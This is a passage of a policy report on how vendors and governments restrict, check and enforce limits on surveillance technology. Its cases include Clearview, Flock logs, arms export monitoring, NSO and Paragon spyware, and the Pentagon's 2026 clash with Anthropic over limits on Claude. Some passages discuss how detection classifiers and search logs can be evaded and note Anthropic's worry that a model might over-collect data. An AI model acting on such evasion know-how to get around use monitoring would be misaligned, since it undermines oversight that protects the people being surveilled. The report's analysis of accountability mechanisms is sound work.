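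Because Israel worried about foreign court orders, the contract reportedly includes a secret signal. If a court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell anyone, the company must send Israel a payment based on the dialing code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States or 3,900 for Italy. Google called the suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it has no process for getting around confidentiality orders. A 2022 Israeli Justice Ministry opinion warned that French and German supply chain laws might lead to orders restricting service to Israel. Even if a no-suspension clause stops a company from leaving by choice, the company must still obey courts in the countries where it operates.

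The Microsoft case strengthens the argument when viewed from the ministry's side. Microsoft withdrew services seven weeks after a newspaper article, based on evidence that did not include the files themselves. It gave the ministry a hearing, but the company itself decided whether its terms had been broken.

Those are reasons to restrict how and when a provider may suspend service, but they don't justify letting the customer use the service for anything. Nimbus reportedly restricts suspension and also allows any use. A contract could guarantee the tax office and the hospitals uninterrupted service while still letting the provider refuse to host an archive of a whole population's phone calls. Microsoft's cutoff was about that narrow, and the ministry kept its translation tools and its protection against cyberattacks. The harder disagreement is over the archive, because intelligence officers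 who rely on it to stop attacks would call it an essential system too.

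## What have limits on facial recognition and license plate readers achieved?

Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit after the harm had occurred. Five years earlier, during the June 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it had taken the simpler course of saying it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until strong regulation was in place. Amazon announced its own pause. Campaigners and legislators have since restricted police tools through a lawsuit against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and state laws on biometric data and license plate records.

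### When the vendor refuses to sell

Microsoft prohibits customers from letting anyone use Azure's facial recognition "by or for" a US police department, according to its *What is the Azure Face service?*. The word "for" extends the ban to contractors who run searches on behalf of police. Customers must apply for the service and accept the rule in an online portal, so Microsoft can turn a police department away before it has access. Microsoft has said that it rejected a California department's request for real-time facial recognition on body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

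The same ban is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. In spring 2024 Microsoft added a clause on police use to the terms of Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reported that an early version accidentally left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", and so banned US police from the service altogether. Microsoft soon restored the words. The accidental version would have been much easier to enforce, because Microsoft usually knows whether a customer is a police department. Under the corrected version, a detective may use the model to summarize witness statements but not to identify a face, and Microsoft can tell the two uses apart only by looking at what the detective uploads.

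The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services bars facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department", which does not cover the FBI or ICE. The code also forbids all customers from persistently tracking a person without consent. That rule would restrict ICE considerably, but an agency could ignore it if its contract had an "any lawful use" clause that took precedence over the code.

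Amazon's wording is looser. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, state that Amazon "has implemented a moratorium" on police departments using Rekognition, its image analysis service, to compare faces in criminal investigations. The wording describes Amazon's own action and doesn't explicitly prohibit the customer from doing anything, though a judge would probably read it as a ban. Police may still use Rekognition to find missing persons. Amazon announced the pause for one year, then extended it indefinitely in 2021, and the terms of May 2026 still contained it.

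The Rekognition terms don't define "police department", so it is less clear who counts as one. When a Justice Department disclosure mentioned the FBI's use of Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in it showed a violation, since the service has many features that don't involve faces. Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's facial recognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

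Neither company's limit on police use applies to armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyze images of Palestinians with facial recognition (as relayed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). Amazon said it could not see its customers' workloads. Under the Nimbus contract, it reportedly could not have restricted this use even if it had known.

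The AWS terms for law enforcement agencies that may use face comparison are better drafted than the moratorium. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before acting on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency may not use Rekognition for "sustained surveillance of a specific person" without an independent review, such as a court order, unless somebody's life or safety is at risk. It must also publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. A reporter can check whether that description exists, and most use restrictions don't allow even that kind of check.

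Microsoft and Amazon set their own limits on police use of facial recognition, and no one else has a right to enforce them. If Amazon lifted its moratorium, no one could sue. The limits have lasted six years, but they probably affected where police bought facial recognition more than whether they bought it, since Clearview was willing to sell to them.

### The Illinois law and its exemptions

Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites and computed a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the face, from each. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. No statute clearly forbade this in most of the United States. Illinois was the exception because of its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008.

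The Act protects "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry", and doesn't use the word "surveillance". A private company needs a person's informed written consent before it collects any of these, and may not sell them. Clearview argued that the Act didn't apply because it excludes photographs. According to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, a case summary in George Washington University's litigation database, DAIL, the company also argued that the Act could not reach conduct outside Illinois and that the First Amendment protected its work. In August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

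Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue a company that violates their rights and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. The fixed sums mean they don't have to prove a loss, whereas an AI vendor would have to in a federal contract dispute. In 2024, legislators reduced companies' exposure by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

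The Act does little to restrict police directly, because it doesn't apply to state and local agencies or to their contractors "when working for" them. A police department in Illinois could search Clearview's database, and Clearview could claim the exemption while it served that department. The exemption doesn't mention federal agencies, so a company working for ICE would need another defense.

### What the Clearview settlement added

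The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview in 2020. Its customers had included private companies and individuals, and the contractor exemption doesn't cover sales to them. The groups used this legal weakness to win a limit on sales to police as well. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the Illinois chiefs of police, pointed out in ASIS's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business* that the groups could not have won that limit by suing the state.

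The Circuit Court of Cook County approved the settlement with Clearview AI on May 11, 2022. The *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars the company from giving most private companies and individuals access to its database, anywhere in the country. The ban also covers government employees who aren't acting in their official capacity. For five years, Clearview may not give any state or local agency in Illinois access, even through a free trial for one officer.

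A consent order is an agreement that a judge signs and can enforce. If Clearview sold to the Chicago police, the six groups could ask the same court to hold the company in contempt, without proving that the sale harmed them. Clearview and an Illinois sheriff can't agree to ignore the order, whereas an AI lab and an agency can drop a use restriction from their contract whenever both want to. The order also binds the seller and not the government, so it avoids the rules that generally stop courts from ordering federal agencies to keep their contracts.

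The companion agreement, ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, gives Clearview another reason to comply. The groups promised not to sue Clearview over its business practices again as long as it keeps to the terms. An AI contract could copy that structure by making something the agency wants depend on compliance.

Other terms are weaker than they sound. Clearview agreed to delete its old faceprints, but it may recreate them while operating under an exemption, and the groups acknowledged that it would. Illinois residents must send Clearview a photograph to opt out. A filter for removing Illinois pictures relies on location tags in the files, which many online photographs lack. Only the parties can enforce the order, so residents cannot sue under it if police run a search on them in violation of its terms.

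The order also doesn't restrict federal agencies, "even those in Illinois" in the agreement's words, so an immigration agent in Chicago can search a database that the city's police can't. Clearview's federal business has since grown. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* found that ICE had spent nearly $4 million, partly to investigate assaults on officers. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) puts ICE's contract at $9.2 million, though that figure may include optional years. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed a one-year, $225,000 contract, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*.

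The main limit on that agent was a 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive that barred using a face match as the only basis for enforcement action. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reported that the department had removed the directive from its website without making clear whether it still applied.

### How search logs exposed immigration searches

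Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record their license plates. Police departments can open their records to one another, and the ACLU's Jay Stanley describes the result as a giant nationwide surveillance system that needs no warrants. Since 2024, Illinois has forbidden its police to share plate data for immigration enforcement. California's attorney general reads a 2015 state law as barring police from sharing plate data with any federal or out-of-state agency.

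Flock's system prompts officers to type a reason for each search and logs the answer. In May 2025 researchers obtained the Danville, Illinois, police log through a public records request. It included searches by departments elsewhere. 404 Media counted more than 4,000 searches that local officers had apparently run for federal agencies or for immigration purposes, with reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, argued that this was unsurprising because ICE had long wanted such data. Another log showed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

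Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced in June 2025 that outside agencies had searched the plate data of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, 262 times on immigration matters in the first months of the year. In August, an audit by his office found that Flock itself had given CBP access to Illinois data. Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies and began blocking searches whose stated reason violates state law. It announced further auditing controls a year later (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*).

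The official figure is almost certainly too low, because it depends on officers typing the true reason for a search. Many who did so probably didn't know that the search was forbidden or that anyone would read the log. Now that Flock blocks the word "immigration", an officer can type "investigation" instead. An AI prompt should be harder to disguise because it has to describe the task, though on a classified network someone with clearance, such as an auditor, would have to read it.

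Local audits also don't extend to outside agencies. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from a site that campaigns against license plate readers, describes a South Carolina town whose civilian audits and public portal don't reach the thousands of outside agencies that search its cameras. A town may see the reason an officer in another state typed for a search, but it can't question or discipline that officer.

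Punishment is uneven too. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026, The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers using plate databases for unauthorized purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or exes. An officer in San Jose looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The city fired him, but prosecutors brought no charges, at least partly because California's law on unauthorized searches doesn't cover plate data. Through an executive order, Missouri's governor now requires officers to state a legitimate purpose and agencies to audit searches every month, and has asked legislators to add "very serious consequences" for violations.

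### Comparing the limits

| Limit | Whom or what it bars | When it ends | What outsiders can check | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview order | Most private buyers, and Illinois agencies | Never for private buyers, May 2027 for agencies | Police purchasing records | The six groups |
| Amazon's moratorium | "Police departments", undefined | When Amazon decides | Police purchasing records | Amazon |
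| Microsoft's ban | State and local police, and anyone acting for them | When Microsoft decides | Police purchasing records | Microsoft |
| Illinois biometric law | Companies that collect faceprints without consent | No end date | Little until someone sues | People whose data a company took |
| California plate data law | Sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies, on the state's reading | No end date | Search logs, on request | People harmed, and the attorney general |

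The Clearview order is the firmest of these limits, largely because it restricts a sale. An outsider can look for an invoice from Clearview to an Illinois police department without knowing what any officer searched for. The order also leaves little room for dispute because it names the barred agencies and an end date, but the ban on sales to those agencies expires in five months.

An officer can get around even a clear sales ban by asking a friend in another department to run the search. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in Austin, Texas, which had banned facial recognition, had got results from a neighboring department at least 13 times. The Clearview order bars the company from giving Illinois agencies access, but it arguably doesn't stop an Indiana officer from running a search for them. An AI contract should therefore ban use "by or for" the restricted office, as Microsoft's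 terms do.

The right to sue made the largest difference in Illinois, where it led to a nationwide limit that no legislature had passed. Public enforcement can also work. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law, and he got $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over facial recognition on Facebook. An attorney general may be less eager to sue over tools that the state's own police rely on, although California's sued the city of El Cajon in 2025 for sharing license plate data outside the state.

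An AI lab can copy a sales ban only in part, because it wants the agency as a customer for everything else. It could refuse to serve a named office, such as a command's domestic intelligence unit, and require the agency to keep a list of which offices have accounts. That would be easier to check than a ban on "surveillance", but the office would also lose help with translation and payroll, and another office could still run the same search.

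## What can AI contracts learn from arms exports and commercial spyware?

An AI lab that wants to keep its model away from one office of an agency has to know who is using it and for what. Governments that export weapons have worked on the same problem for decades. They make the buyer name the user in advance, forbid the buyer to pass the goods on, and send staff to check afterwards. Spyware companies have borrowed parts of this system when they sell to police and intelligence agencies, so they are probably the closest precedent for an AI lab that sells to a government.

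### How an arms sale carries its limits

An American company that wants to sell night vision goggles to a foreign army applies to the State Department for a license, naming the buyer, the end user, the quantity and the intended use. For more sensitive equipment, the army also signs an end-user statement, a written promise about who will hold the goods and where. In the department's version, Form DSP-83, the army promises not to resell the goggles or give them to anyone else without the department's written approval.

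If the US government makes the sale itself, its agreement with the foreign government includes similar promises. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sorted them into three kinds in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). The buyer promises to use the equipment only for authorized purposes, to keep it from unauthorized recipients and to store it securely. If the agreement names no purposes, the purposes listed in the Arms Export Control Act apply, including internal security and legitimate self-defense.

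The Commerce Department regulates exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Sellers can export many of them to most buyers without a license, unless they know the goods will be put to a forbidden use.

Exporting governments check that buyers keep these promises, a practice called end-use monitoring. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons sold by private companies. In fiscal 2025 it started checks on more than 390 licenses and applications in 82 countries, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavorable, down from more than a third the year before. These rates don't describe arms exports in general, because the department uses a watch list to decide which deals may need checking. The most common problem, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate, which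 the department counts against the buyer without having to prove what the buyer was hiding.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program covers sales between governments. US embassy staff must check at least one American-supplied item every quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. They inventory the most sensitive equipment by serial number every year and inspect the storage site. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

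Penalties for breaking export rules fall mainly on sellers and middlemen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025. That July, Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, so end-user rules can be enforced even when the product is software. A foreign government is harder to fine, so the main sanction is to stop selling to it, and US law requires this if the buyer has substantially violated its agreement.

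### What the auditors found

GAO's audit found that the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations as of February 2025. Of these, 53 were still open, and the State Department had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. For 76 of the 158, the Pentagon's tracker didn't show what State had found or how far its review had got. State had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. The official responsible for a 2020 report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization couldn't remember it.

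GAO also examined 12 incidents, chosen to illustrate different problems, and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. An open investigation doesn't prove a violation, so some of those sales may have been reasonable. But the US has reasons to overlook violations, including its alliances and its arms transfers, which totaled $117.9 billion in fiscal 2024. A Pentagon official told GAO that some embassy staff may not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. An AI lab with a large government customer would face similar pressure.

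The most important finding for AI dates from 2022, when GAO concluded that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect use for unauthorized purposes. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can tell whether a rifle is missing but not whether soldiers pointed it at protesters. Most of the restrictions that AI labs want are limits on purpose, which arms monitoring is worst at checking. The Pentagon's tracker lists news reports and social media as the source for 12 incidents and foreign partners' own reports as the source for 15.

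One purpose limit failed because it was vaguely worded. The Pentagon reported that a foreign partner might be using an American aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation, because the sale agreement hadn't clearly defined how the buyer could use the aircraft. It told the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

Monitoring improves with money and staff. The Intercept (2025) reported that early Pentagon reviews criticized the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and checks. Who does the checking also matters. In a review of firearm exports, GAO pointed out that Commerce staff might introduce a business to a foreign gun distributor to promote exports and later have to inspect the same distributor.

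### A state above the seller

Export control works as well as it does because a government enforces it. The government can jail an exporter who lies on a license application and refuse the buyer spare parts and the next generation of weapons. An AI lab that restricts its own government's use of its models has none of this authority. It has only a private agreement with a customer that writes the procurement rules, funds the courts and can switch to a competitor.

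The Pentagon refused to let a vendor limit its use of AI, yet it sends its own staff to inspect other armies' storerooms and count their missiles. Its lawyers would answer that those armies accept limits from an elected government, and that a company has no comparable standing. That seems right, but it concerns who should set the limits, not whether a military can work under limits that outsiders check. Dozens of militaries have accepted such limits to get American weapons.

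### NSO Group's license

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, a program that lets a government read what is on someone's phone. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) reported 60 customers in 40 countries, all state agencies. The company's *Human Rights Policy* (2019) allows customers to use its products only against "serious crime, including terrorism".

The contract clauses that NSO Group has published are stricter than any made public from a Pentagon AI deal. A customer must obtain any warrants its law requires, get written approval from an independent authority, report misuse it knows about and certify compliance when asked. NSO's technical controls are also stronger. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) describes a log of each operator's actions that customers can't alter, limits on each customer's system that only NSO can change, and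 a "kill switch" that shuts the system down remotely. As described, these clauses and controls pass all four tests.

In practice the third test, discovery, was the weak point. NSO can read the log only with the customer's permission. In its 2021 report, NSO wrote that refusing to cooperate with an investigation "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it had softened this to "can result in". In 2020 NSO looked into 12 allegations of misuse, and all but one came from outside whistleblowers, the press or campaign groups. It dropped seven after a first look, for lack of information or because they clearly had nothing to do with its product.

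NSO argued in 2021 that misuse of Pegasus was rare, since allegations amounted to less than 0.5 percent of its uses over three years. That figure includes only the cases somebody noticed and reported, and Pegasus is designed to keep its targets from noticing it.

Unlike most vendors, NSO Group has cut off customers. By mid-2021 it had disconnected five after misuse investigations and ended its dealings with five more over human rights concerns, at a cost of over $100 million. A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg the count was at least seven since 2019, according to The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021). NSO reported suspending or terminating six customers in 2022 and 2023, and one in 2024. Its report for 2025 gave no such figures, according to TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (January 2026). These numbers are hard to check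 because NSO didn't name the customers.

An NSO employee testified that the company had disconnected its service in ten cases because the abuse was so severe, according to an article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. One case involved Princess Haya. A senior English judge found that her former husband, the ruler of Dubai, had hacked her phone.

NSO has always maintained that its customers operate Pegasus and that it can't see whom they target. The Record reported that sworn depositions from NSO executives indicate customers played only a small part in installing Pegasus on phones. If so, the company was better placed to notice misuse than it admitted. A vendor may prefer not to know about misuse, since knowing creates a duty to act and perhaps legal liability. An AI lab that hosts its own model would find it harder to claim ignorance.

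### What WhatsApp won, and what it couldn't prove

The most effective legal action against NSO came from WhatsApp, which had never done business with it. In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued that October, and in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the Northern District of California held NSO liable under computer crime laws and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167.3 million in punitive damages. On October 17, 2025, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the losses, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO has appealed, arguing that the order could force it out of business.

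None of this enforced NSO's rule that its spyware be used only against serious crime and terrorism. WhatsApp didn't have to show that any target was innocent, only that NSO had broken into its service. The injunction also applies regardless of motive. Its main terms, quoted in Rijo (2026), *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, forbid NSO to develop or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp "in any way", or to create accounts there, without written permission.

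Even so, WhatsApp's first attempt to enforce the order failed. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links. Its evidence was a statement by one Meta investigator, who wrote that the accounts matched technical patterns the company had previously linked to NSO. WhatsApp wouldn't disclose the patterns, because spyware makers could then avoid them. On October 16 Hamilton refused, ruling that the evidence fell short of "clear and convincing", though she didn't find that NSO had obeyed the order. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by holding back detail (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

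An AI lab could end up in the same position. If its classifiers flag a forbidden use, the agency will ask how they work, and a full answer would show the agency's analysts how to get around them. An ordinary contract claim has a lower standard of proof than contempt, which helps, but it would help more if the contract specified which records count as proof.

The people whose phones were hacked have done worse in court. Staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news site, were targeted with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. A federal judge in California dismissed their suit for lack of jurisdiction on September 30, 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). Their lawyers at the Knight Institute plan to appeal.

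### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, marketed itself as the careful alternative to NSO. Its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies forbade them to use its program, Graphite, against journalists and human rights activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that Graphite had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea.

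In February the Guardian and Haaretz reported that Paragon had ended its Italian contracts because Italy had broken the terms. Days later a minister told parliament that the contracts were still in force, and the two sides then agreed to suspend them. In June, COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, reported after an inquiry that the two sides had ended the contracts jointly. Paragon told Haaretz that it had terminated them itself, because the authorities had declined its offer to the government and parliament of a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italy's intelligence coordination department confirmed that it had turned the offer down, saying that accepting would have exposed secret activities and damaged its standing with foreign services.

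Both sides had reasons to favor their own account. Paragon had a new American owner and wanted to look strict, and the government didn't want to look like a customer that a spyware company had dropped. But both agree that the vendor asked for a check and the state refused, which is the most important point here. After that, Paragon had little choice but to leave, regardless of which side formally ended the contract first.

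The committee found out more than the vendor did. Graphite keeps a log on the customer's own servers that the customer can't delete, and the legislators could inspect it. They concluded that the agencies had targeted Casarini and a colleague with the authorizations Italian law requires, and found no sign that either agency had targeted Cancellato. Days later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding Graphite on the phones of two more journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague. A log can show what one customer did, but if another customer was responsible, only the vendor is in a position to compare customers.

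### Who decides what counts as a serious crime?

Italy's handling of the two activists shows how a buyer can do what it wants while a ban remains on paper. The agencies said they had targeted the men over suspected help to illegal immigration, not as human rights activists, and the committee accepted this. That turned a ban on spying on activists into a ban on spying on them because of their activism. NSO's contract forbids customers to target people "because of" their politics or their lawful defense of human rights, and this intent qualifier leaves room for the same reinterpretation.

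NSO tried to keep control of its main terms. The clause it published in 2021 lets customers use its spyware only against serious crimes and terrorism, as defined in an exhibit to the contract or in "substantially similar" words in domestic law. If the two definitions conflict, the exhibit prevails. A drafter could do little more to stop a buyer from redefining "terrorism" by passing a law.

The problem is the definitions in the 2023 report. They count "financial crimes" as serious crimes, with no minimum sum. They define terrorism as unlawfully and intentionally causing, attempting or threatening injury or serious property damage, among other harms. The definition "includes" acts meant to intimidate a population but does not clearly require that purpose, so a bar fight might technically qualify. What counts as "unlawfully" also depends on the buyer's own law.

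A tighter list would help, but the buyer would still decide whom to suspect, and a government that prosecutes its critics can nearly always name a crime. In September 2020, a few months after the attacks on El Faro's phones began, President Nayib Bukele announced that his government was investigating the site for money laundering. El Salvador has denied being an NSO customer. If it was one, it could have cited that investigation, since money laundering is a financial crime under any definition. The vendor would then have to show that the suspicion was a pretext, using evidence held by the government. In Thailand, the phone of the activist Jatupat Boonpattararaksa was infected three times in 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case* (2025).

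AI contracts that permit "any lawful use" give the buyer even more discretion because they don't limit use to serious crimes. OpenAI's weapons clause is closer to NSO's position without the exhibit, because the clause depends on what the department's own policy requires.

NSO's definition of national security threats may be its most useful, because it names things that don't count, such as exposing wrongdoing by the government or suppressing industrial unrest. Limits that apply whatever the buyer's reasons seem to hold up better still. NSO has long said that Pegasus can't target phones with American numbers. In 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware against at least nine State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it, and who had foreign numbers. The limit apparently worked as designed, and anyone could have foreseen that it wouldn't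 protect Americans with foreign numbers.

### What carries over to AI

The practice of naming end users carries over well to AI contracts, which could list the offices that have accounts. The log could also record each user's unit. One Golden Sentry case began when an official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested they had gone to the wrong unit. With an account list, an auditor could notice a similar mismatch. The list won't reveal a forbidden purpose, but it helps an auditor narrow the search.

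The arms export requirement for consent before transfer carries over to AI with some changes. The contract should bar the agency from giving the model, or access to it, to another agency or a contractor without the vendor's written approval. With AI, the more serious risk is that the agency will share results. Unlike night vision goggles, a list of names can be sent to another department in seconds, so the clause has to cover outputs too. Agencies would resist this, with some reason, because sharing intelligence is part of their job. A ban only on sharing results that the first office could not itself have used under the law or the contract would be easier to accept.

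Checks after delivery would work for AI contracts only if they examine how the system is used. Counting accounts once a year would repeat Golden Sentry's mistake of tracking inventory rather than use. The checker needs access to the logs and shouldn't work for the sales team, a separation that Commerce's experience with firearms suggests is easy to get wrong. The best idea to copy from Blue Lantern is that refusing a check has consequences of its own. NSO had a version of this rule and weakened it, and Paragon had to drop a customer to get the same effect.

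The physical controls used for arms mostly don't carry over to AI. A missile has a serial number, sits in one place and can be fired only once. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them without breaking a physical seal, and the same account can run a thousand harmless tasks and a forbidden one in an afternoon. The vendor's own cloud is the closest AI equivalent to a storeroom that inspectors can visit.

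When a lab sells to its own government, there is also no regulator above both parties. NSO, the maker of Pegasus, has one in Israel's defense export agency, which has refused it several licenses. But that agency serves a state with its own interests. The New York Times reported in 2021 that after NSO cut off Saudi Arabia over suspected abuses, the Israeli government encouraged it to resume working with the Saudis. If an American lab sells to a foreign interior ministry, Washington could in principle back the lab's restrictions, as it does for arms exporters. If the lab sells to the Pentagon, the U.S. government would have to enforce the restrictions against itself.

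## Can the government penalize a vendor for insisting on restrictions?

In early 2026, the U.S. government responded to Anthropic's use restrictions by trying to cut the company off from all federal business and from every company that works with the military. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of that response. Judge Rita Lin in California held it illegal, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let one important part stand.

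### How a contract negotiation became an ultimatum

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

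Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft terms from December 4 to March 4. Anthropic gave technical and moral reasons for its position. Its testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A manufacturer's judgment about what its product can safely do is an ordinary part of a sale, like the maximum load on a crane, but a general has much less reason to defer to a company's values. In a January 15 email, Amodei relied on the technical reasons, writing that his proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave".

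At a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders also said the department could get an exception to a red line by calling the company in real time. This was a concession for Anthropic, whose policy otherwise banned both uses outright. Michael's later memo described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Both descriptions seem fair. Under a flat ban, an officer knows in advance that the use is prohibited and plans without Claude. If exceptions depend on a phone call, the officer may build a plan around Claude and then learn during an operation that an executive won't approve it or hasn't picked up. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing on the exceptions beforehand.

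Meanwhile both sides argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a January essay, and he gave an interview to The New York Times in February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails stayed polite, though both men complained in them about the coverage.

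On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

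### Could the government have forced a sale?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders.

The Act probably doesn't reach as far as Hegseth suggested. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that it had never supplied an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could have replied that the rules allow Commerce to direct otherwise, and that Hegseth's department was asking for a product it already used, under a license with two sentences deleted. No court seems to have decided whether the government can use the Act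 to remove a restriction from a software license.

The department never invoked the Act, but threatening to do so hurt its case. Judge Lin reasoned that officials who thought Anthropic essential to national security could not also have thought it a danger. The government can partly answer this, because a supplier it distrusts is more worrying if it also depends on that supplier. But an official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to want to force it to deliver more of them.

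### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

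A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further in his own post, ordering the designation and announcing that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". A firm that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer shoppers' emails would have had to give up either its Army sales or Claude.

Agencies with no role in national security complied within days. The regulator that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced it was ending all use of Anthropic products, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and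 several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael finished his four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The determination relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary of defense keep risky suppliers out of national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives the heads of executive agencies a similar power. Anthropic challenged the use of the first statute in California. It challenged the use of the second in the D.C. Circuit because Congress requires cases under the 2018 act to be filed there.

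### Judge Lin's ruling in August

Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of the case without a trial.

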